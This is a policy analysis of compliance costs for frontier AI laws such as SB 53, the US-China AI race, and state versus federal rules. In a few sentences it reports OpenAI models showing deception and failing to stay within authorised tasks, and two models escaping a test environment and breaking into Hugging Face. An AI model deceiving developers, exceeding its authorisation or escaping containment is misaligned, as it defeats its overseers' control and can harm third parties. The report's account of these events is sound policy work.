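A binding promise costs a company little if it would have kept the promise anyway, but becomes expensive when competition tempts the company to drop it. Anthropic gave this temptation as a reason to pass SB 53, saying that without the bill, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes. SB 53 could therefore go from nearly free today to costly in two years, because it would be preventing cuts that companies would otherwise make.

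Trade groups still objected. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet called quarterly reporting unnecessary and warned of a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They wanted at least 60 days to fix a violation before any penalty. They also worried that hackers or foreign governments could obtain the confidential summaries. An estimate of routine staff time does not include the risk of such fines or leaks.

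### Strong models below the threshold

The laws may also cover fewer models than lawmakers expected. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. The figures surprised people who follow the subject closely, since outside estimates had typically been higher.

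SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (later training that rewards a model for good answers) towards the total. Anthropic counted them too, according to a clarification relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Another user in the thread noted that "most" allows for the very largest models to exceed the line. If even one does, Anthropic is still a frontier developer and needs a framework. But a Claude model below the line doesn't need a transparency report, and Anthropic doesn't have to report incidents involving it.

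IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

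Until recently, researchers worried more that compute thresholds would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, concluded that regulators would have to raise such thresholds over time or cope with a large number of models. Both problems can occur together, because cheaper chips bring more unremarkable models above a fixed threshold while better training methods let some of the best models stay below it.

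Lowering the American threshold would probably cost large developers little, since those that sell in Europe already have duties there starting at 10²⁵ operations. The cost to small companies would depend on the revenue test. If the $500 million test stayed in place, a start-up above the new threshold would have to give California only the short report and any incident reports. As an alternative to lowering its threshold, the EU can designate a model that falls below it, based on factors such as test results and number of users. California's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027.

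### Estimates and who made them

An early dispute in Europe shows how wrong a cost estimate can be. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), the Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that technology companies help fund, estimated that the proposed act would cost €31 billion over five years. The estimate relied on a study for the European Commission, written partly by the Brussels research institute CEPS. That study had found that compliance could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system.

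CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the Center had misused the 17% figure. It applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of all AI systems, and only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work. Applying it to all AI systems would by itself make the estimate roughly 7 to 20 times too high. Neither side was discussing frontier models, since the 2021 proposal had no separate duties for them.

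*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the Act for large general-purpose models. That draft was the most demanding version then under discussion. The analysis assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation repeated after a failed first attempt, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total came to about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10²⁶.

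The Future Society expressed these sums as 1.34% and 0.07% of the investment in each model, and called them negligible. The percentages are probably too low, because the investment includes the full price of chips that a company can reuse for its next model, while it has to pay for compliance each time. The euro amounts are more useful, though they are based on interviews and comparisons with other industries rather than any company's accounts.

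The closest thing to an official US estimate comes from a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The rule would have required developers of the largest models to report quarterly, which the department expected to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. Rinehart (2025) calculates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that this is 333 hours per company if there are 15. Three industry groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

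Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, distrusts official estimates of this kind and instead asked chatbots to estimate the hours as if they were compliance officers. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) reports estimates for the original RAISE bill of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each year after that. These are guesses, since chatbots have no experience of compliance work, and Rinehart called an earlier set "heroic". They also include time for yearly audits and a reasonableness test for releases, neither of which is in the amended law.

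Even so, the hours cost relatively little. At $100.61 an hour, the lawyers' wage that California's economists used for a privacy rule, 2,810 hours cost about $283,000. At $500 an hour for an outside law firm, they cost about $1.4 million.

California's official figures for SB 53 cover the state's own spending, not what the law costs companies. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) gives $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards for eight staff at the state Justice Department, plus $2.5 million to plan a public computing cluster. Part of the Justice Department's figure is for reviewing incident reports, a job the final law gave to another office.

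The much larger sums cited in the debate about state AI laws are usually the costs of broader rules. For instance, AEI's *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* quotes an estimate of $42 million up front and $24 million a year for the University of California's health system alone. That bill, AB 1018, covered automated decisions about people. It would have applied to hospitals and state agencies that use AI, while SB 53 applies to a handful of companies that build it.

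Estimates of the annual cost of frontier rules range from about $30,000 for simple reporting to perhaps €6 million for a company with four very large models a year subject to the strictest European draft. All of these estimates could be several times too high or too low. Even at the top of the range, a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for SB 53's full requirements, would spend around 1% of its revenue on compliance.

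### Who can afford a fixed cost

Most of these costs are fixed, so a law that barely affects a large company could ruin a small one. If the costs came to $1 million a year, they would take up 0.02% of a $5 billion research budget but 20% of a $5 million budget, enough to pay several researchers. Which companies are exempt therefore matters more than the average cost.

SB 53's drafters evidently considered that a revenue threshold could discourage companies from growing. During the bill's passage, they raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million and required only a short report from smaller frontier developers. For a company at the threshold, a $1 million compliance cost is 0.2% of revenue, which is probably too little to make it hold back its growth, though nobody has tested this.

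But the exemption weakens the law's protection of the public. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 argued that coverage should depend on the model's risk, not the developer's size, because small companies can build dangerous models too. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a strong model with fairly modest resources. The expert group that Newsom appointed after his 2024 veto had also cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. Removing the revenue test would in principle protect the public better, but it would impose the full $1 million cost on the company with a $5 million budget.

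Cheaper compliance would make this choice easier. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI systems will be able to run evaluations, compile transparency reports and watch for incidents. Frontier developers are well placed to use these tools. Automation helps less with the decisions that make a framework binding, such as whether a worrying test result should stop a release.

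### Delay

Critics of AI safety rules are right to worry more about delayed releases than about paperwork, because a delay can cost far more. Suppose a new model would earn a developer $100 million a month more than the old one. Six weeks of delay would then cost nearly $140 million, many times any compliance estimate above, though the company might recover some of that later.

SB 53 lets a company publish its report on the day of release, so the law need not delay a release. But companies do delay models for their own reasons. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street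 Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

If the successor counts as the replacement, customers waited between two and six weeks longer for a new flagship. A law requiring OpenAI to meet the same standard would not have added to this delay, but it would have delayed a rival with lower standards, which is presumably the purpose of such a law.

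The episode is weaker evidence about rules that involve a regulator. OpenAI ran its own tests, knew the model and could decide within days. A government office with a backlog might take months to decide the same question, or might wrongly reject a model. Outsiders also can't tell how much SB 53 influenced the decision, since the law already requires OpenAI to follow its published framework.

### California before and after

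Critics made their most specific predictions about California legislation. In August 2024 OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned in *Fortune* that the bill would harm open-source development and academic research.

They were objecting to SB 1047, a much stricter law than SB 53. Besides the shutdown capability and liability described earlier, SB 1047 would have created a state board for frontier models, required outside audits and prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would have been $10 million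 for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

Newsom's veto message mentioned innovation, but compliance costs were not his main reason. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted any framework to be based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. But he rejected waiting for a catastrophe, and said a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. Kaplan's disclosure supports Newsom's doubts about using size to identify dangerous models, but SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

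Li later helped lead the expert group whose report shaped SB 53. Legislators then narrowed that bill further to meet opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

The predicted exodus of AI companies from California has not happened. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco, and Google is still based in Mountain View. Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. It released Claude Fable 5 in June, then Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 by November, while OpenAI released the GPT-6 models.

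This comparison proves little by itself, mainly because Kwon and Li made their predictions about a law that never took effect. If their opposition helped produce a lighter law, the lack of damage can't show that they were wrong about the original. Investment has also surged around the world for reasons unrelated to California, and without a similar place that has no such law, nobody can tell whether it would have grown even faster without one. The law is eleven months old, and the figures don't count start-ups that founders decided not to create. The companies' locations are also weak evidence, because SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention where a company is based, so a move to Texas wouldn't obviously free it from the law.

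If companies kept their revenue just below $500 million, or their training just below 10²⁶ operations, to escape the duties, that would be stronger evidence of a burden. Anthropic's smaller training runs are probably not an example, because Anthropic asked legislators to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, which a company trying to avoid the rules would be unlikely to do.

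## Whether regulation would cost the United States its lead over China

President Trump made the China argument to reporters in Ireland on 13 September 2026, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The day before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Trump accepted that some regulation was needed but named no rule, and that he said the United States was leading and he wanted "to keep it that way".

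In June, former White House "AI czar" David Sacks warned that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that overregulation could erase that lead, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz made a similar case in May 2025, when he told a Commerce Committee hearing that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030 and that America had to choose between its own entrepreneurial tradition and European command and control.

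The argument has four premises: there is a race whose winner gains a lasting advantage, the American lead is short, safety rules would use up much of that lead, and China does not restrict its own developers. The conclusion follows only if all four are at least roughly true.

### What winning would mean

Politicians who warn that regulation would let China win the AI race rarely say what winning would mean. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten asked whether a Chinese win would leave Americans importing language models or facing "a bunch of killer drones". Winning could mean selling most of the world's AI, having the stronger military, setting standards that other countries follow, or being first to build AI that improves itself. These advantages would last for very different lengths of time.

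The strongest argument that leading in AI would bring a lasting advantage comes from people who expect AI to take over AI research. If a model can speed up work on its successor, the first developer to build such a model progresses faster from then on, and a lead of a few months could grow into years. Situational Awareness, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that the resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued more modestly in May 2026 that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms that govern AI.

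History offers some reasons for doubt. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949, but did not turn that monopoly into permanent supremacy. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained most from general-purpose technologies by spreading them through the economy rather than by inventing them first. Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, called Anthropic's view of the race dogmatic and accused the company of ignoring contrary evidence.

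Being first in AI has not yet brought a lasting advantage. Since 2023, American companies have been first to reach every new level of capability, and a Chinese company has reached the same level within months each time. This fits Ding's view, but the pattern could change once AI does most of the research.

The first two premises are therefore in tension. If a rival can close the gap in a few months, being ahead has not been worth much so far. A short lead matters enormously only if AI is close to some threshold, most obviously the ability to build better AI. But people who expect AI to reach that threshold soon usually think it is dangerous as well. Aschenbrenner writes that every month of lead will matter for safety too, because two countries in a close race would abandon caution. On that view, a lead is valuable partly because the leader can use some of it to take precautions. Trump, who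 called the warnings about existential risk a "hoax", relies on the race having high stakes but does not accept the reason most people give for thinking they are so high.

### How long the lead is

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes two ways to measure a lead. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Policy depends on the forward-looking gap, but nearly all published estimates are of the backward-looking one, because estimating the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

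Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, though the comparison includes models only up to December 2025. In a separate Epoch AI comparison, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Because the best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, this is a fair but imperfect proxy for the current gap between the two countries.

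The US government's estimate is longer. In the spring of 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office within NIST, the federal standards institute, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, including software engineering and mathematics. Two were held out, meaning developers could not have trained on the questions, which makes the result harder to inflate. DeepSeek's own technical report gave a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Each side had some interest in its estimate, and the true lag could easily lie between them.

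Then in July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding, which builds the part of software that users see. Analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought the model could narrow the gap to weeks.

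A week after the release, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One of its benchmarks tests whether a model can build a working attack from a given software flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A model can evidently match the top models at building web pages and still be far behind them at hacking.

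The disagreement has continued. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days on one new index. On another index it scored 46 or 47, which was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the best open-weight model is as capable at cybersecurity as the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

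| Estimate | Period | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to end of 2025 | Chinese and American models on a combined index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on the same index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI at NIST | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, in the Council on Foreign Relations account | Spring 2026 | Its own V4 and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
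| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Progress Index, in the EconoTimes account | Autumn 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and one closed American model | About 3 months |

Some widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford finding that the performance gap had shrunk to 2.7%. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record despite the lower April figure, so the two presumably measure different things. A few percentage points can represent a week's work on an easy test or a year's on a hard one, so such figures are nearly useless for deciding whether America can wait 45 days without losing its lead.

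Sacks's range is at the high end of these estimates but isn't unreasonable. All of them cover only released models, so they exclude whatever developers have in the laboratory. They also change abruptly, because a single release can halve the gap. *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump said in July that America was leading "by a lot". If that were true, the United States could easily spend a few weeks on testing without losing its lead.

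### What a delay would cost

The 45-day access period in Senator Mark Warner's stronger bill is 17 to 25% of the six-to-nine-month US lead that Sacks describes. For a company that already shares its models 30 days early, the bill would add 15 days, which is 6 to 8% of that lead, or less if those days overlap with the company's own tests.

If every American model comes out 45 days late but research continues during the wait, the whole schedule moves back 45 days once. The delay doesn't grow with each new model, so multiplying the 45 days by the number of models would overstate it.

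Amodei's proposal is different because it would interrupt research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He wants legislation to require this of frontier developers, along with risk assessments and outside testing, but opposes a general pause. Over three generations, the waits would total 180 to 270 days, equal to the whole lead Sacks described.

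That total assumes that American research stops completely during the wait and Chinese research carries on at full speed. To see how much depends on this, suppose that the two countries normally progress at the same rate. During a wait of *d* days, American research runs at a fraction *u* of its normal speed and Chinese research at a fraction *c*. The lead then shrinks by

*d* × (*c* − *u*)

If American research stops during the waits (*u* = 0) and Chinese research continues at normal speed (*c* = 1), three waits shorten the American lead by 180 to 270 days. If American research instead runs at half speed, the loss is 90 to 135 days. If Chinese research also slows, to 80% of normal speed, the loss is 54 to 81 days. If both slow equally, the lead does not change when measured in normal research time.

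American research would probably not stop. Amodei has said that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, according to The News International's *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ are fueling growing concerns over AI* (2026). While waiting to use a new model, researchers could keep working with the previous one, run experiments, and test the new one. How much they lost would depend on how much better the new model is at research. If it would have doubled their speed, they would be working at half the pace they could have had. Waiting would therefore slow research most when the new model is the biggest improvement, which is also when the case for checking it is strongest.

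Chinese research might slow too, because part of it relies on American models. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this through millions of exchanges. An analysis summarised in ChinaTechNews.com's *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) argues that regulating American developers would slow China, since Chinese advances are closely tied to the American pace.

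A rule that delays public release would plausibly slow Chinese developers too, because nobody outside a company can copy a model that they can't query. A rule that restricts only internal research is less likely to slow them. If Anthropic could sell a new model but not use it to build the next one, Chinese developers could still copy it, and could even use it for their own research through intermediaries. Preventing this would require delaying public release as well, at a higher commercial cost. Chinese companies' progress also doesn't come entirely from distillation, so it would continue during a long American pause.

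The Trump administration has already imposed one real delay. In June 2026 it blocked two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds, and restored access several weeks later, as Mitchell reported. OpenAI also limited a release at the administration's request. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July but must have trained most of it before the block, so the delay can't explain the model. In November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, above the earlier trend, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Delaying public access by a few weeks evidently did no visible harm to American progress. But this is only one case, and nobody knows what Anthropic would have released without the delay.

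People who fear delay can accept this arithmetic and still object to the rules. The lead could be at its minimum of four months when a rule applies, and 45 days would then be about 37% of it. Reviews can also run longer than planned, and the 45 days in Warner's bill is a minimum. The extra 7.2 months that Stern measured for new kinds of medical device is about as long as the average lead over China. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University and former Senate adviser, told the Associated Press that testing the strongest models before release was a "reasonable idea" but could greatly slow development if it took too long (Binkley and O'Brien (2026), in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

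Their most serious point is that if AI research starts to speed itself up, generations will get shorter while the legal wait stays the same. A 60- to 90-day wait slows a developer with six-month generations to between 67 and 75% of its normal pace, and one with three-month generations to between 50 and 60%. Three waits would still reduce the lead by at most 270 days, but the faster developer would lose that time over about 15 to 18 months, compared with 24 to 27 for the slower one. If China then crossed the threshold first, America might have no way to catch up, whereas a law that turned out too weak could be strengthened later.

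This is a good argument against letting a regulator withhold approval indefinitely and against repeated delays imposed regardless of what China is doing, but not against requiring published safety frameworks or yearly audits. A law could partly address the concern by letting the developer proceed after a firm deadline, or by shortening the wait when the measured US lead falls. It is also not obvious that a law that is too weak would be an easier mistake to undo than one that is too strict. If the threshold is as important as this argument assumes, an accident on the way to it could also be irreversible.

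### Chips, copying and talent

American developers have far more computing power than Chinese ones, and that matters more to the lead than any cost of compliance. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If safety rules took 1% of America's computing budget, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would fall from 7.2 to 7.1. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

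These figures slightly overstate the US advantage. Chinese companies rent American chips in third countries, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. But Chinese production won't close the gap soon. An analysis cited by Anthropic and reported by The Decoder puts Huawei's computing output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects China's main chipmaker to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, which the group considers the years most likely to decide the race.

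If only computing power mattered, China ought to be more than seven months behind. Distillation helps explain why the gap is smaller. Reuters warned in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) that the practice could undercut the curbs on chip sales, since it lets developers build on abilities that American companies paid to create. Better security around American models could therefore protect the lead without faster releases.

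Talent is the other part of the explanation. Caixin Global reported that China produced 41% of the top AI papers, but many Chinese researchers work in the United States. The think tank MacroPolo found in its *Global AI Talent Tracker* that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. The $100,000 fee that Trump put on new visas for skilled workers in September 2025 could affect the American lead more than an audit does, though nobody has measured either effect.

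In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, who handles national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to chips was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from limits on them, but events in November 2026 gave his claim some support. That month the Commerce Department issued a rule on data centres outside the United States that use American chips. Suppliers will need an export licence if a data centre gives companies from China or other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Chips rented in such data centres had been crucial to the development of Kimi K3.

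The expected effects are large. Moonshot usually releases major models six months apart, but expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The Chinese company Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and may now have to wait until 2027. Tencent has also announced a delay, and Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028 (EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026)). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimated in late November that the lag could reach nine months.

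These are forecasts, many from unnamed insiders who may want to convince Washington that its rules work or to win sympathy at home. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* also attributes the squeeze partly to American companies' own measures against distillation. Even so, one added six-month gap between Moonshot's models would be about as long as three of Amodei's shorter waits combined, so the two policies could offset each other.

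The administration's record on chips is difficult to reconcile with its argument against safety rules. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than it had previously been allowed to export to China, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. Supporters usually argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deny Huawei the revenue it needs to catch up. That may be right over ten years, and a later section describes export controls on satellites and encryption that hurt American industry. But if every month of lead matters too much to allow a 45-day safety check, it is hard to see why selling China its scarcest resource would be acceptable.

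The November rule also shows that regulation does not in itself make America lose its lead. The rule reduces American suppliers' sales and makes them wait for a licence, but it probably extends the lead.

### Chinese models in American companies

American companies could also lose customers because of a safety rule, even if it didn't change which country has the best models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, cost 40% less than Anthropic's previous flagship, and Moonshot published the model's weights so that companies could run and adapt it on their own machines. If a safety rule delays American models or makes them more expensive, some buyers will choose Chinese ones instead.

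In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), the chairs called this a security risk that would take years to reverse. They wanted to keep such models out of federal contract work and recommended building up American open models.

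But this happened before any federal safety law existed, and the companies' reasons were price, quality and control over the software. An audit that costs a frontier developer a fraction of 1% of its revenue will barely change a 40% price difference. A rule that stopped American developers from publishing model weights would have a much larger effect, because it would leave that market to China.

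The spread of Chinese models creates a harder problem for supporters of safety rules. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by analyzing security fixes that had not yet reached users. A US law can make Anthropic keep a similar ability behind safeguards, but it can't recall weights already downloaded from a Chinese company. US safety rules therefore protect the public from such abilities mainly while the US lead lasts.

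That time still has value if defenders use it. When the most capable hacking models remain restricted for six months, software companies can use them to find and fix flaws before everyone has equivalent models. But a rule that shortened the lead would also shorten the period in which it helps. This limit applies mostly to misuse, because a model that escaped its developer's control in California would be a problem for the United States even if a Chinese company were six months from building the same thing.

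### What Chinese developers have to do

On 29 July 2026, Trump said in response to reporters' questions that China had "virtually no controls" on AI and that he did not want restrictions that left America second. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face.

Taken literally, the statement is false. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots. The accompanying technical standard lists 31 risks, including inciting subversion, discrimination and infringing privacy. Companies must test their models with at least 2,000 questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions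 the standard says it should refuse.

Two later sets of rules apply more broadly. Since September 2025, companies must label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's hidden data. A new article in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in effect since 1 January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it sets no detailed duties for frontier developers. In December 2025, the internet regulator published draft rules for AI companions, which would require a human to take over when a user threatens suicide.

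The authorities enforce these rules. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but could not open it to the public until 31 August, after official approval. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 generative AI services. In a campaign that spring it removed more than 3,500 AI products and about 960,000 pieces of content, mostly for offences such as operating without registration, faking people's faces or voices, and spreading rumours.

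Hardly any of this concerns catastrophic risk. The tests check for forbidden content, so a model can pass them even if it is very good at hacking or at deceiving its developer. The 2023 measures also exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public, so they do not cover a dangerous model that a laboratory keeps internal. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to report on risks from internal use.

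Chinese policy on catastrophic risk relies mainly on guidance. Version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a government standards committee published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and misuse for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but is not binding. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. In December 2026, EconoTimes reported on a document attributed to DeepSeek that sets three tiers for releasing models, depending on how they compare with the strongest open-weight model and the global frontier. If the document is genuine, Chinese developers may eventually stop publishing the weights of their best models.

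Trump's statement is therefore much closer to the truth about the kind of rule Congress is debating. A Chinese developer faces no binding equivalent of an SB 53 safety framework at home, although the EU's duties apply if it sells a large enough model in Europe. It does need a form of approval before releasing a public service, a requirement that American developers have been told would cripple them. Chinese companies have nonetheless stayed within months of the frontier with a fraction of the computing power. Political tests impose a different burden from tests for dangerous abilities, so this record doesn't show how much an American approval requirement would burden developers, but it is evidence against the idea that any mandatory check before release is fatal to a country's AI industry.

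### Prospects for an agreement

If both countries slowed down together, most of the China argument would no longer apply. In September 2026, Xi Jinping was publicly more supportive of controls on AI than Trump was, contrary to what Trump's argument would suggest. Gold (2026) wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position. Xi has said since at least April 2025 that AI must remain safe, reliable and controllable, and China has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. Trump told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" the technology.

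Xi's position may be sincere, but it also serves China's interests. A country that is behind in AI has good reason to ask the leading country to slow down, and Chinese diplomats can support global rules knowing that the United States will probably refuse them. A binding domestic rule that held back a Chinese frontier model because of catastrophic risk would be evidence of good faith, but China has not adopted one.

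The two governments have agreed on a narrow point before, when Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement required no inspections and did not set either country back in the commercial race. Trump and Xi met in May 2026, and Xi was due to visit the White House in late September, where AI was likely to be on the agenda.

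A limit on training would be much harder to agree on, because each side would need to check that the other was keeping to it. Inspectors can count chips in a large data centre, and America's advantage in chips would give it some leverage in the talks. But Anthropic has disclosed that it trained several frontier models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the less computing a frontier model needs, the easier it is to train one where inspectors aren't looking.

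## Whether a patchwork of state laws holds companies back

Congress has passed no AI safety law, so the only American AI safety rules come from the states. President Trump objected to this in November 2025, writing in a post quoted by Fox News that "We MUST have one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50" state regimes. Three weeks later he promised an executive order. He wrote that "You can't expect a company to get 50 Approvals every time" it wants to do something, in a post reprinted in Raw Story's *'Destroyed in its infancy!' Trump makes major AI policy announcement*.

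Trump signed the order on 11 December. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives three objections to state laws: fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups; some of the rules force "ideological bias" into models; and some regulate activity beyond the state's borders.

Some critics of the patchwork want a single national rule, while others want no rule for now, which is what they would get if Congress blocked the state laws and put nothing in their place. One test is whether a critic would accept the same duties in a federal law. Representative Jay Obernolte would, since he co-wrote the FRONTIER Act. Trump's position is less clear. In his order he asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the White House sent Congress a framework for one in March 2026. But by September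 he was saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, which is an argument against any rule, state or federal.

### The moratorium and the December order

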